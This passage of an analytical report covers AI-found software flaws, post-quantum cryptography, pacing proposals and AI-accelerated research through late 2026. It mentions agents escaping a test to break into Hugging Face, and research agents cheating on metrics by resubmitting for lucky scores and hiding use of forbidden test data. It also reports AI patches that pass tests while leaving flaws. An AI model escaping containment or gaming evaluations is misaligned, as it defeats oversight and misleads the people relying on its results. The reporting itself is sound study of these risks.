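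It is also unclear how many of the reported flaws matter. The firms confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He examined 34 and concluded that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor.

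Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it. The ledger partly addresses this. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the details, and reveals the details after the secrecy period. Anyone can then recompute the hash to check that the details haven't changed. This can show that Anthropic had a finding on record, but not that the flaw was serious.

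OpenAI's open-source program sends maintainers patches as well as reports, after experts at the security company Trail of Bits have reviewed the work. OpenAI reports 1,885 issues in 65 projects and 661 patches, 458 of which maintainers accepted. That is about one accepted patch for every four issues, twice Anthropic's rate, though the two companies chose different projects and count differently.

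Maintainers still have to examine such patches carefully. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six serious and complicated flaws. The models rarely closed every route to an attack without breaking something else, and they often wrote code that passed the tests but left the underlying mistake in place. Six hard cases can't show how well AI patches ordinary flaws, but they show that an accepted patch can be incomplete.

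### How long the head start lasts

A developer can refuse to serve attackers, but it can't stop them from downloading an open-weight model and removing its safeguards. Defenders' head start therefore lasts roughly until open-weight models catch up.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap at four to eight months. Both figures are a year old and describe general ability, so the gap in hacking ability could be different.

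More recent statements roughly agree, though they are not measurements. In August 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that several companies had released open-weight models with cyber abilities "only a few months behind the frontier". Anthropic was less specific about open-weight models, but in June it expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

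If open-weight models were three to eight months behind, they would have matched Mythos Preview between July and December 2026. The first Glasswing partners would have had a head start of three to eight months, and those that joined in June would have had one to six months. Anyone who stole the weights could have ended the head start at any time.

That is enough time to review and patch a flaw if somebody starts immediately, but not if the flaw sits in a queue for half a year. Each new frontier model gives defenders a new head start on the flaws that only it can detect, but attackers can meanwhile use older models on any flaws left over from the previous round. Many attackers don't need even an older frontier model. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, says in Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* that mid-tier models already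 give them a real advantage.

### The argument that restriction hurts defenders

The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, accepts that open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones but opposes restricting access to the best models. Saxe expects serious attackers to avoid models whose owners watch for abuse and use open-weight ones instead, so restrictions would mostly keep the best models from defenders. Saxe thinks defenders would gain more than attackers from wide access because they are far more numerous, have more computing power, and can check their software before releasing it. Skilled attackers can already get into almost any organization by older methods, so AI adds less to what they can do. Saxe would make the strongest cyber abilities widely available in closed models, with monitoring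 and a rapid response to abuse.

The July break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, supports part of this argument. Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, recounts that Hugging Face's staff first tried to investigate with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because it involved submitting the attackers' commands and code. The staff then switched to a Chinese open-weight model and reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

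Ondrejka, whose company sells AI software to the military and would benefit from easier access, concedes that the safeguards exist for a good reason. An investigator and an attacker may need to ask the same questions. Vetting can tell them apart better than a filter, but intruders can steal a vetted user's login.

To see when staged access helps, suppose every defender needs five months to find and fix the flaws a new model can detect, and attackers get an equally good open-weight model in month 4. If the developer releases its model to everyone at once, without effective safeguards, attackers can use it from the start.

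| Defender | Gets the model | Attackers get one | Finishes fixing | Months exposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone, if everyone gets it at once | Month 0 | Month 0 | Month 5 | 5 |
| Vetted early | Month 0 | Month 4 | Month 5 | 1 |
| Admitted in month 4 | Month 4 | Month 4 | Month 9 | 5 |
| Admitted in month 8 | Month 8 | Month 4 | Month 13 | 9 |

Early access greatly reduces the exposure of the vetted defenders. Other defenders are no worse off than under a general release if they get the model by the time attackers have one, but each month they wait after that adds a month of exposure. They can limit this exposure by using the open-weight model themselves, as Hugging Face did. So Saxe's objection is much stronger against restrictions that outlast the head start than against a short period of early access for the people who maintain the most important software.

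Saxe may also be too optimistic about how quickly defenders would use wider access. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, reviews nine arguments that cyber conflict favors defense and nine that it favors offense, and finds no single answer to which side AI will help. Defenders control their own networks, for instance, but they have more bureaucracy and their systems have to keep working. A hospital can't let an AI agent rewrite its ventilators' software without testing the changes, whereas an attacker loses little if an attempt fails. The summary of *One does not simply defend agentically*, by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also says that defenders can't use AI the way attackers can.

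Hospitals and water companies may not have anyone who can run these models. OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* asks governments and AI companies to give them practical help as well as access. OpenAI plans to reach many of them through outside security providers. TechInformed notes that this shifts more responsibility for oversight onto the providers. One security company found that abuse of such providers' remote-management tools was already the largest category of attack it tracked on computers and other devices.

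### Small open-source projects

Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect leaves out most open-source projects. A small library can still matter a lot, because thousands of larger programs may include its code without their users knowing. Its only maintainer may be a volunteer who works on it at weekends.

Anthropic's main response is OSS Scanner, a free service it launched in October. Any open-source project can apply for regular scans by Anthropic's strongest models. The company has also given $4 million to open-source organizations, and OpenAI has committed $17 million in credits and direct support.

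Scans help less if nobody has time to deal with the results. Under the new service, maintainers do more of the sorting that outside firms used to do. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of minor and moderate flaws only in public, because its maintainers were receiving so many. This saves them work but gives up the secrecy that was supposed to protect users until a patch was ready.

Fewer, better-checked reports may work better. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted program that checks each flaw and attaches evidence before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported in 15 projects. The program reported this figure itself, and those few projects may have been unusually responsive, but 80% is far above Anthropic's 12%. The difference suggests that paying people to check reports and write patches would now protect small projects more than another flaw-finding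 model would.

### Fixing DNA screening before publishing the weakness

Biologists have used a similar approach with DNA orders. Companies that make DNA for laboratories use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences, so they can question or refuse a suspicious one. AI tools can redesign a protein so that its sequence looks different but it might still work the same way. The software could then miss it.

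In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues, a team led from Microsoft, used AI to redesign proteins of concern and tested whether several screening programs would catch the results. They worked only on a computer and made none of the proteins. Some programs missed many of the redesigned versions. The researchers told the developers privately, helped improve the software and published only afterwards. The improved programs caught, on average, about 97% of the versions judged most likely to work. The team kept the most sensitive data out of the paper, and an independent organization decides which researchers may see that data.

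This went better than most of Anthropic's open-source reports because only a few developers had to change their software, and each update covered every later order at the companies that installed it. The safeguard was in place before publication, but the AI design tools were already public when the researchers began, so someone could have used them to get past the screening before it was updated. The new software also has no effect on orders placed with companies that don't screen.

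## Replacing encryption before it is broken

A weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method is harder to deal with than a coding flaw like the one in wolfSSL, because everyone using the method has to replace it. Cryptographers began preparing replacements for the internet's main methods years ago, in case someone built a powerful quantum computer. No such computer was known to exist by December 2026, when two AI companies announced they had found weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use.

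### What public-key encryption does

A browser and a website that have never been in contact need a shared secret key, but anyone on the network between them can see what they send. Public-key cryptography lets them agree on a key anyway. In a toy version, both start with the public numbers 5 and 23. The browser picks a secret number, 7, raises 5 to that power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 17. The website picks 3, does the same calculation and sends 10. The browser then raises 10 to the power of 7, and the website raises 17 to the power of 3. Both divide by 23 and get a remainder of 14, which becomes their key.

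An eavesdropper sees 5, 23, 17 and 10, but needs one of the secret numbers to work out the key. Trying every possibility is easy with numbers this small, but real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or a related calculation on elliptic curves. Cryptographers believed that no ordinary computer could recover those secrets in a useful time. Public-key methods also produce the digital signatures that show a website is genuine or that a software update comes from its real maker.

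In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could recover the secrets quickly by finding repeating patterns in these calculations that ordinary computers can't find efficiently. The encryption that a browser uses once it has a key is much less vulnerable, so engineers mainly need to replace the key agreement and the signatures.

### Eight years to choose a standard

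NIST asked cryptographers for replacements in 2016, and 69 candidates entered the first round the following year. Researchers spent years trying to break one another's designs. Rainbow, a finalist for digital signatures, survived until early 2022, when a researcher broke its smallest version in a weekend on a laptop. A few months later, other researchers broke SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys, in about an hour on a single processor core.

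In August 2024 NIST published three standards: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on the difficulty of finding the point nearest to a given position in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. SLH-DSA is slower but serves as a backup because it relies on different mathematics.

### From a standard to wide use

Key agreement on the web has switched quickly to post-quantum encryption. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web pages for many other sites, turned it on by default in October 2022, before the standards were final. heise online's *Cloudflare Report* attributes the rapid growth since then to browser updates and puts the post-quantum share at 52% for 2025. According to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), the share of human traffic to its network passed half in the last week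 of October 2025. In Britain the share was about 70% by December 2026, according to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

Cloudflare's figure covers only part of the route. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) explains that a browser connects to Cloudflare, which may then open a separate connection to the website's own server. That second connection can still use the old encryption.

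Other software has also adopted post-quantum encryption methods. OpenSSH, which administrators use to control remote servers, made one its default in 2022. The messaging app Signal added one in 2023, and Apple's iMessage did so in 2024.

Signatures are much further behind. An ML-DSA signature takes up at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. Cloudflare's other reasons for finding signatures harder to switch include long-lived keys and dependence on other companies' systems and certificates (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Administrators must also turn off the old methods, or an attacker may be able to force a connection back to them. In April 2026 Cloudflare expected to be extending post-quantum signatures across its products until 2028.

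The public record on US government systems consists mostly of plans and deadlines, which don't show how many systems have switched. An executive order set deadlines in June 2026, and Kelley (2026) reports in *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption* that agencies then had to submit plans and switch in phases. NIST was still publishing a roadmap for using its standards in October, as Dille (2026) reports in *NIST issues roadmap for transition to post-quantum encryption standards*. The National Security Agency (NSA), which oversees security for the most sensitive networks, announced in October that new commercial equipment for those networks must support the new methods from 2027, and that by 2030 agencies must phase out older systems that can't support them (NSA, 2026).

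### Why a late switch can't protect recorded traffic

An eavesdropper can record an encrypted conversation today and wait for a way to read it. The recording contains everything the two computers sent to agree on their key, so anyone who later breaks the method they used can recover the key and read the rest. Switching to a new method protects only later conversations. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

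The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the timing into a simple inequality. Let *x* be the number of years a message must stay secret, *y* the years a switch will take, and *z* the years until someone can break the old method. Some secrets will leak if

*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose a hospital's medical records must stay secret for 15 years, switching to new encryption will take five, and someone will break the old method in 12. The last records encrypted the old way must then stay secret until 20 years from now, eight years after the method is broken. To protect every record, the hospital would have had to finish switching three years ago.

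Signatures don't have quite this problem, because nobody can go back and forge the signature on a software update that a computer installed last year. That made it reasonable to switch key agreement first. But some devices check signatures using hardware that may be impossible to update. If a factory installs such a device the year before its signature scheme is broken, the owner may have to throw it away.

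### The findings of November and December 2026

Two sets of findings became public within a week, and they concern different cryptography.

Anthropic published the first on November 30. An internal model had produced several results about lattices, including a quantum algorithm for some of the problems that ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on. Anthropic had shared the work two weeks earlier with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside experts. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack "falls far short" of compromising the NIST standards. It would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with more than 300 digits, to break even their smallest versions. Older attacks need vastly less computation and are still far from practical.

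If the work needed to break a system grows like 2ⁿ, where *n* is the size of the problem, going from *n* = 100 to *n* = 200 multiplies the work by about 10³⁰. If it grows like *n* raised to the power log₂ *n*, the same step multiplies it by only about 20,000. The work for Anthropic's algorithm shows this slower kind of growth, so enlarging the lattices in a certain way would add less security than cryptographers had thought. ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach their higher security levels differently.

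CIRG expects the attack to improve, and thinks the important question is whether improvements will make the standards easier to break. It still recommends continuing the switch, since a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far less work. It also advises using the highest practical security level, combining methods that rely on different mathematics, and making each method easy to replace. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and some of its other results support a less efficient kind of lattice system.

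The second set concerns cryptography already in use, and the details of the findings are secret. On December 2, the NSA and two other US bodies said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current systems. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, NSA (2026) urged operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their switch and told them to prioritize signatures in firmware and hardware.

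On December 3, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research that Anthropic reported, was still confident in its post-quantum standards, and wanted organizations to switch to them faster. It also promised a faster timetable for retiring the old methods. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST's stated confidence appears to refer to the published lattice work and doesn't address the secret findings.

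The NCSC had learned of the secret findings from the United States through classified channels. Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on December 3 that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice results (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and declined to say which algorithms it affected or whether an attacker would need a quantum computer.

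Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on December 5 that they were the source. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), they said each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They don't affect NIST's new standards, which rely on different mathematics. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods.

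| Switch to post-quantum cryptography | Earlier target | Target after the findings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, own systems | Several years away | First half of 2027, critical systems sooner |
| Cloudflare, full switch | 2029 | 2027 |
| Britain, highest-priority systems | End of 2030 | Unchanged |
| US national security systems, retiring equipment that can't switch | 2030 | No new date, but operators should accelerate |

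Outsiders have tried to guess which methods are weak. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda looked at which ones the NSA told operators to remove. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), he infers that the most common elliptic curves, with 256-bit keys, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. No official has confirmed this.

Soghoian worries that secrecy will cause panic, and that a rushed switch will cost more and could take important systems down. But publishing the details while nearly everyone still accepts the old signatures would help attackers. Soghoian also cites a Reuters report of December 6 that the NSA had shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for any future work. Those restrictions would make it harder for AI companies to follow CIRG's advice to share what they tried and which systems withstood it.

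### What was planning and what was luck

Cryptographers could prepare because Shor had described the attack precisely, decades before anyone could carry it out. They knew which methods would fail and could test candidate replacements against the same kind of attack. This fits Sandberg's view that a danger is easier to predict when it follows from a technology's defining feature.

Having a single standards body also helped, because browser makers and website operators could all adopt NIST's choice. By contrast, American railways waited years for a common coupler, and shops still face several rival protocols for AI agents. NIST's open contest also exposed flaws in Rainbow and SIKE before either became a standard. But a flaw in a common standard would affect everyone, and two of the three standards rely on lattices. NIST is assessing nine more signature methods, and CIRG wants it to give high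 priority to more varied designs, even if they are somewhat less efficient.

The new key agreement method could also replace the old one with few other changes. A browser and a server agree on a method at the start of each connection, and can use the old one if either doesn't support the new one. A few large companies could therefore switch much of the web through ordinary updates, without breaking anyone's connection. Many connections combine the old and new methods, so an eavesdropper has to break both.

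Luck was part of the reason the replacement also withstood the newly found weaknesses. The designers had to avoid the mathematics that Shor's algorithm attacks, which made the new methods more likely to escape other attacks on that mathematics too. But nobody had tested them against future AI models, and one of those might have found a practical attack on lattices instead. Valsorda finds the published results somewhat reassuring because they suggest that AI companies examined the new standards and found nothing worse.

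The timing was also lucky. NIST did not plan its work around AI, but it published the standards about two years before the companies announced their findings. It also helped that the companies told the government before telling anyone else. Nobody outside intelligence agencies can be sure the companies were the first to find the weaknesses, and Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew.

Engineers also prepared in the wrong order for one version of the new threat. With quantum computers still years away, they could protect recorded traffic first and leave signatures until later. If attackers can exploit the new weaknesses with ordinary computers, forged signatures could become a danger much sooner, and the work of replacing signatures has barely begun.

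### If the findings had come in 2020

Since the weaknesses have always existed, a mathematician could in principle have found them in 2020. NIST had no standard then. That July it was still considering 15 candidates, including Rainbow and SIKE, and almost all web traffic used the old methods.

Engineers would probably have rushed one of the candidates into use. Google and Cloudflare had already tested two of them, including SIKE, in real browser connections in 2019, so some of the software existed. Users were safe in that test because it combined SIKE with an elliptic-curve method, but if the elliptic-curve method had been the broken one, they would have depended on SIKE alone. An early version of ML-KEM was also among the finalists, so a hurried choice could have turned out well.

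Even a good choice would have taken years to spread. Most human traffic to Cloudflare had switched by October 2025, a little over five years after July 2020. If an emergency had halved that time, the old methods would still have carried most of this traffic for more than two and a half years, and eavesdroppers could have recorded it. The damage might have been smaller if the weaknesses had affected only some methods. Valsorda thinks that larger elliptic curves and RSA, an older public-key method, might serve as a stopgap today, and they could have in 2020 too.

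Officials would also have had more trouble warning the public. In 2026 the NSA could tell everyone to switch without revealing what was wrong, because the replacement was ready. A similar warning in 2020 would have alerted attackers that there was a weakness to find, before most defenders had anything to switch to.

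## Who can change the order, and how much

One organization can often bring a safeguard forward on its own, while holding back a dangerous technology usually requires cooperation from everyone who could build it. NIST, for example, could start work on quantum-resistant encryption without anyone's permission, and without stopping anyone from building a quantum computer.

### Paying for a safeguard

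Solar power shows what patient funding can do. Early panels were far too expensive to compete with coal, but governments and companies kept improving them, at first probably because they worried about running out of fossil fuels. The 20% fall in price with each doubling of total shipments can be written as

price = starting price × 0.8^(number of doublings)

The price falls to 51% of its starting level after three doublings in the number of panels, and to 11% after ten doublings, or about a thousand times as many panels. Going from 1 million panels to 2 million lowers the price by the same percentage as going from 1 billion to 2 billion, so a subsidy changes the timing most when the technology is new.

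The formula makes this look more reliable than it is. Part of the link between price and sales exists because cheaper panels sell better. Sandberg adds that people may notice such curves mainly in technologies that survived. The approach also suits mass-produced goods, such as secure chips, better than research, such as interpretability.

Governments have sometimes developed technology much faster than usual. Sandberg thinks the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each brought their goal forward by a decade or more, but calls them bad examples because both were part of an arms race and used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. IFP prefers the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine program, which it credits with helping to produce a vaccine in nine months, more than ten times the normal speed. One method was promising to buy doses before anyone knew whether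 they would work. But scientists had been working on mRNA vaccines for decades, so the program is mainly evidence that money can shorten the last stage of a safeguard's development.

One funder can make a large difference to AI safety research because the field is small. In 2025, the Institute for Progress estimated that it made up about 2% of AI papers and received roughly $100 million a year. A single donor could have doubled that budget, but doubling the number of experienced researchers would have taken longer. Funding also can't guarantee that anyone uses the results, just as many drivers didn't use seat belts when carmakers began selling them.

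### When bans hold

A ban may work without all the conditions that Sandberg found helpful: visible equipment, weak demand and a single authority. In 2006 the United States stopped its banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling websites. Determined gamblers found ways around this, but it kept a large American market from developing. Governments could similarly enforce a ban on AI through the companies that make advanced AI chips, although the demand for AI is far stronger.

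Bans also affect research and business more than they affect the technology itself. Recreational drugs remain widespread after decades of prohibition, but scientific research on them fell drastically, because researchers depended on grants and their employers' approval, while dealers were already breaking the law. A law against dangerous AI would similarly affect a company that needs investors and a data center more than someone running a downloaded model. A badly drafted law could also stop safety researchers from studying the models that criminals were using.

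Cutting off funding is weaker than a ban because other funders can step in. In 1996 Congress barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos, which excluded most work on embryonic stem cells. Private funders still paid for it, and several states later funded it too, to keep researchers from moving abroad.

An imperfect barrier can last a long time. IFP notes that nuclear weapons have spread more slowly than most experts expected. Sandberg attributes this partly to how hard the materials are to get, but even more to political pressure.

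### When rivals won't wait

A government may deploy a risky technology it would rather hold back because it fears a rival will deploy it first. Stafford and colleagues find that this choice depends on how far behind the government is and how much it fears the rival winning.

A simplified version with a single decision shows why. Suppose a state's rival is waiting for a safer version of a technology. The state can also wait, or it can deploy a risky version now, with a 20% chance of disaster (an invented figure). Winning is worth 0, losing −0.6 and a disaster −1.

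| Position of the state | Chance of winning if it waits | Chance of winning if it deploys now | Value of waiting | Value of deploying now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Far behind | 0% | 5% | −0.60 | −0.65 |
| Close behind | 10% | 40% | −0.54 | −0.44 |
| Level | 50% | 60% | −0.30 | −0.32 |

Only the state that is close behind gains by deploying the risky version. The state far behind would risk a disaster for very little gain, and the state that is level has a good chance of winning anyway. All three would wait if losing were worth only −0.3, and all three would deploy if it were worth −0.9.

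In the full model, both states learn as the race goes on, and the leader may take more risk because it expects a desperate rival to take more risk too. When enmity is only moderate, a state that is behind holds back from taking risks until it catches up, so close races are more dangerous than lopsided ones.

This makes it hard to predict the effect of slowing a rival down. Export controls might discourage it from racing if they leave it far behind, but might push it to take more risks if they leave it only slightly behind. IFP supports export controls but expects the lead they provide to run out, and thinks the United States will waste that lead unless it uses the time to build safeguards. Reducing enmity looks safer, since in the model it either lowers the risk or makes no difference.

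A race can also continue after the original reason for it has gone. Fear of a German bomb helped start the Manhattan Project, but American scientists tested the first nuclear weapon in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. According to Stafford and colleagues, the physicists still feared a global catastrophe at the time, because one of them had wrongly calculated that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

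### The pacing proposals of 2026

In September 2026 Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in safety was no longer enough, and that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer. He expected progress to still seem fast under his proposal. According to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026), leaders of some of the other largest AI companies added their support within two days.

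Any of these companies could slow down by itself, but that would do little to slow the frontier, which advances as fast as the fastest company. Suppose three companies are level and one halves its pace. After a year it is six months behind, and the best available model is as capable as it would have been otherwise. Slowing the frontier therefore requires all the leading companies to slow down, and before long their Chinese competitors as well. An agreement among rivals to hold back their products could break competition law unless a government approved it.

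The AI Futures Project's Plan A relies on the governments of the United States and China to pause together under inspection. Gan's models of how long to pause also rely on a regulator or a treaty. Governments can bind unwilling companies, but they take far longer to negotiate than a chief executive takes to change a company's plans.

OpenAI's October blueprint recommends security rules and defense funding that would make safeguards arrive sooner without slowing capability research, so these measures need less cooperation between rivals than a slowdown would. They would help most against theft and cyberattacks, and much less against a model whose own goals are dangerous.

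### AI is speeding up its own development

Pacing has become harder because AI now does part of the research that makes it more capable. The best outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, the evaluator that also investigated the Hugging Face break-in. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data.

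METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Scores on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analyzing Anthropic's scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

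METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase and everything else for about 0.2. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. To return to its old pace, Anthropic would have to slow down by nearly half, and by more if AI keeps getting better at research.

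The public can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up. The benchmarks are also getting too easy for the best models, and a higher score doesn't guarantee an equal improvement at messier work. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model. Even so, some acceleration seems likely, since every version of the analysis found it.

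A company that plans to become more cautious at a certain threshold also has to notice when it gets there. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Faster research can shorten or lengthen the exposure window, depending on what it speeds up. Suppose that, at the old pace, a dangerous capability would come into wide use in 24 months and its safeguard in 30. The safeguard needs 18 months of research, then 12 months of legislation and installation, which AI doesn't speed up.

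| Speed of research | Capability in wide use | Safeguard in wide use | Exposure window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old pace for both | 24 months | 30 months | 6 months |
| Both doubled | 12 months | 21 months | 9 months |
| Capability doubled, safety 1.5 times as fast | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| Capability doubled, safety six times as fast | 12 months | 15 months | 3 months |

With capability research at double speed, even instant safety research would only just close the window, because legislation and installation alone now take as long as developing the capability. A more realistic way to shorten the window is to start both before the safety research is finished, for instance by having a government pass the law and arrange the purchases early.

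### Can safety research speed up as much?

AI agents can already do some safety research well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems to reduce in small open-weight models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each problem, five agents worked for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research, proposing and testing training methods, and sharing their results.

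A method's score on each test was the share of the gap to 100% that it closed, so raising a model from 60% to 90% would score three-quarters. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five tests, which falls to zero if any test shows no improvement. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

The best-scoring method for each problem also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods that the researchers then tried on models up to 4.7 times as large still worked. These results make it less likely that the agents had merely found tricks for passing particular tests. When the agents worked on only one test, however, the improvement did not carry over.

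Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The researchers proposed ideas for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. This took the agents an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long would have cost about $130 in AI services, not counting the chips for training, while a researcher earned $1,200 for eight hours.

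The contest was uneven. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it was probably due in part to luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. They conclude that people should choose the tests, agents should search for methods, and people should then refine what the agents find.

Monitors also detected cheating by the agents in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, or about 38. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score, and others hid their use of forbidden test data. Chen and colleagues excluded those runs, but any cheating the monitors missed would still be in the results.

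All of this concerned failures that researchers already knew how to measure. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) says that measuring the success of alignment research, rather than known failures, is "enormously challenging". An agent can reduce a model's score for deception in an afternoon, but no test shows that the model will stay honest once it is much more capable.

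*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that automation may benefit capabilities more than safety, partly because a model that hides its misbehavior makes it hard to tell whether safety is improving at all. The paper also suggests that automation could help safety, because AI agents leave much more detailed records than human researchers do and a company can monitor them continuously, which would be unacceptable with people. Agents might also free researchers to spend more time checking results, though a company could use that time to build a stronger model instead.

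Capability research probably still has the advantage, but nobody has measured how large it is. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part before METR reached a conclusion. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track whether AI speeds up their safety teams as much as their other teams. Staff surveys would be the easiest way to start. Randomly assigning people to do similar tasks with or without AI would take more effort but be more reliable, since people can misjudge how much time AI saves them.

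### Speed up safeguards, slow AI down, or leave it alone

IFP, Sandberg and Vitalik Buterin put most of their effort into speeding up safeguards. Their best argument is that this work can start immediately, without every rival's agreement. Many safeguards would be worth having even if the worst fears about AI proved wrong, because hospitals need secure software and new vaccines anyway. Sandberg adds that researchers welcome new money and resist limits on their work, so programs that fund safeguards are easier to pass than restrictions.

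This approach is limited because some dangers may have no adequate defense. Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are pessimistic about it because biological weapons look much easier to build than to defend against. They also regard losing control of superintelligent AI as the default outcome, and outside safeguards would be little use against that. They want countries to build the means to halt frontier AI development and then halt it, possibly for decades, until researchers have good reason to believe they can continue safely.

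Barnett and Scher admit that a halt would be hard to arrange, would delay the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy. Much of their case for a halt depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and the median estimates in the surveys of AI researchers mentioned earlier were only 5% to 10%. Their argument for building an off switch is stronger, because even someone who doubts that AI will escape control might want one in case of terrorism or war.

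The two sides disagree less about biology than they do in general. IFP thinks that speeding up defense may be enough in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same AI as attackers and install fixes quickly. In biology, it fears that a virus could spread faster than anyone could distribute vaccines, so it also wants to keep some capabilities away from most people, for example by screening DNA orders. Amodei's proposal also falls between the two sides, since it would slow capability research without stopping it.

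The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect society to have more time to develop safeguards. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI's effects depend on how fast people and institutions adopt it, and that adoption is much slower than improvement in the models. Factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors, and hospitals and courts are careful about new tools for good reasons. Society could then develop many safeguards as problems appear, as it did with cars. They also favor making society more resilient over restricting who can have AI.

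Slow adoption is a good reason to expect gradual change in medicine or law. It gives less protection against attackers, because a few of them can do great damage with a tool most companies haven't adopted yet. Safeguards also spread slowly, as the backlog of unpatched software shows. Adoption is also fast in some places. Millions of people set up Muse within weeks, and AI companies are among the quickest to use AI in their own research.

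Others oppose steering altogether. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and that no central planner knows enough to direct an economy. Von Neumann doubted that anyone can separate useful technologies from harmful ones, which supports the same conclusion.

Opponents of steering can also point out that established industries often use the public interest as an excuse to block competitors. Sandberg's examples include Canada's ban on margarine, which lasted with one interruption from 1886 to 1949 and owed much to lobbying by dairy farmers. A large AI company could likewise support safety rules that only large companies can afford to follow. This is a serious objection to licenses and bans. It applies less to research grants or a promise to buy vaccines, which don't stop anyone from competing,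 although companies can lobby for those too.

If AI leads to better medicine, people will die because of a delay, and anyone proposing one should count those deaths. But even if nobody intervened, investors and customers would still decide most of the order in which technologies arrive, and IFP argues that they pay too little for things that benefit everyone. For example, a company has little reason to develop a vaccine against a virus that doesn't exist yet, even if AI is making that virus easier to design.
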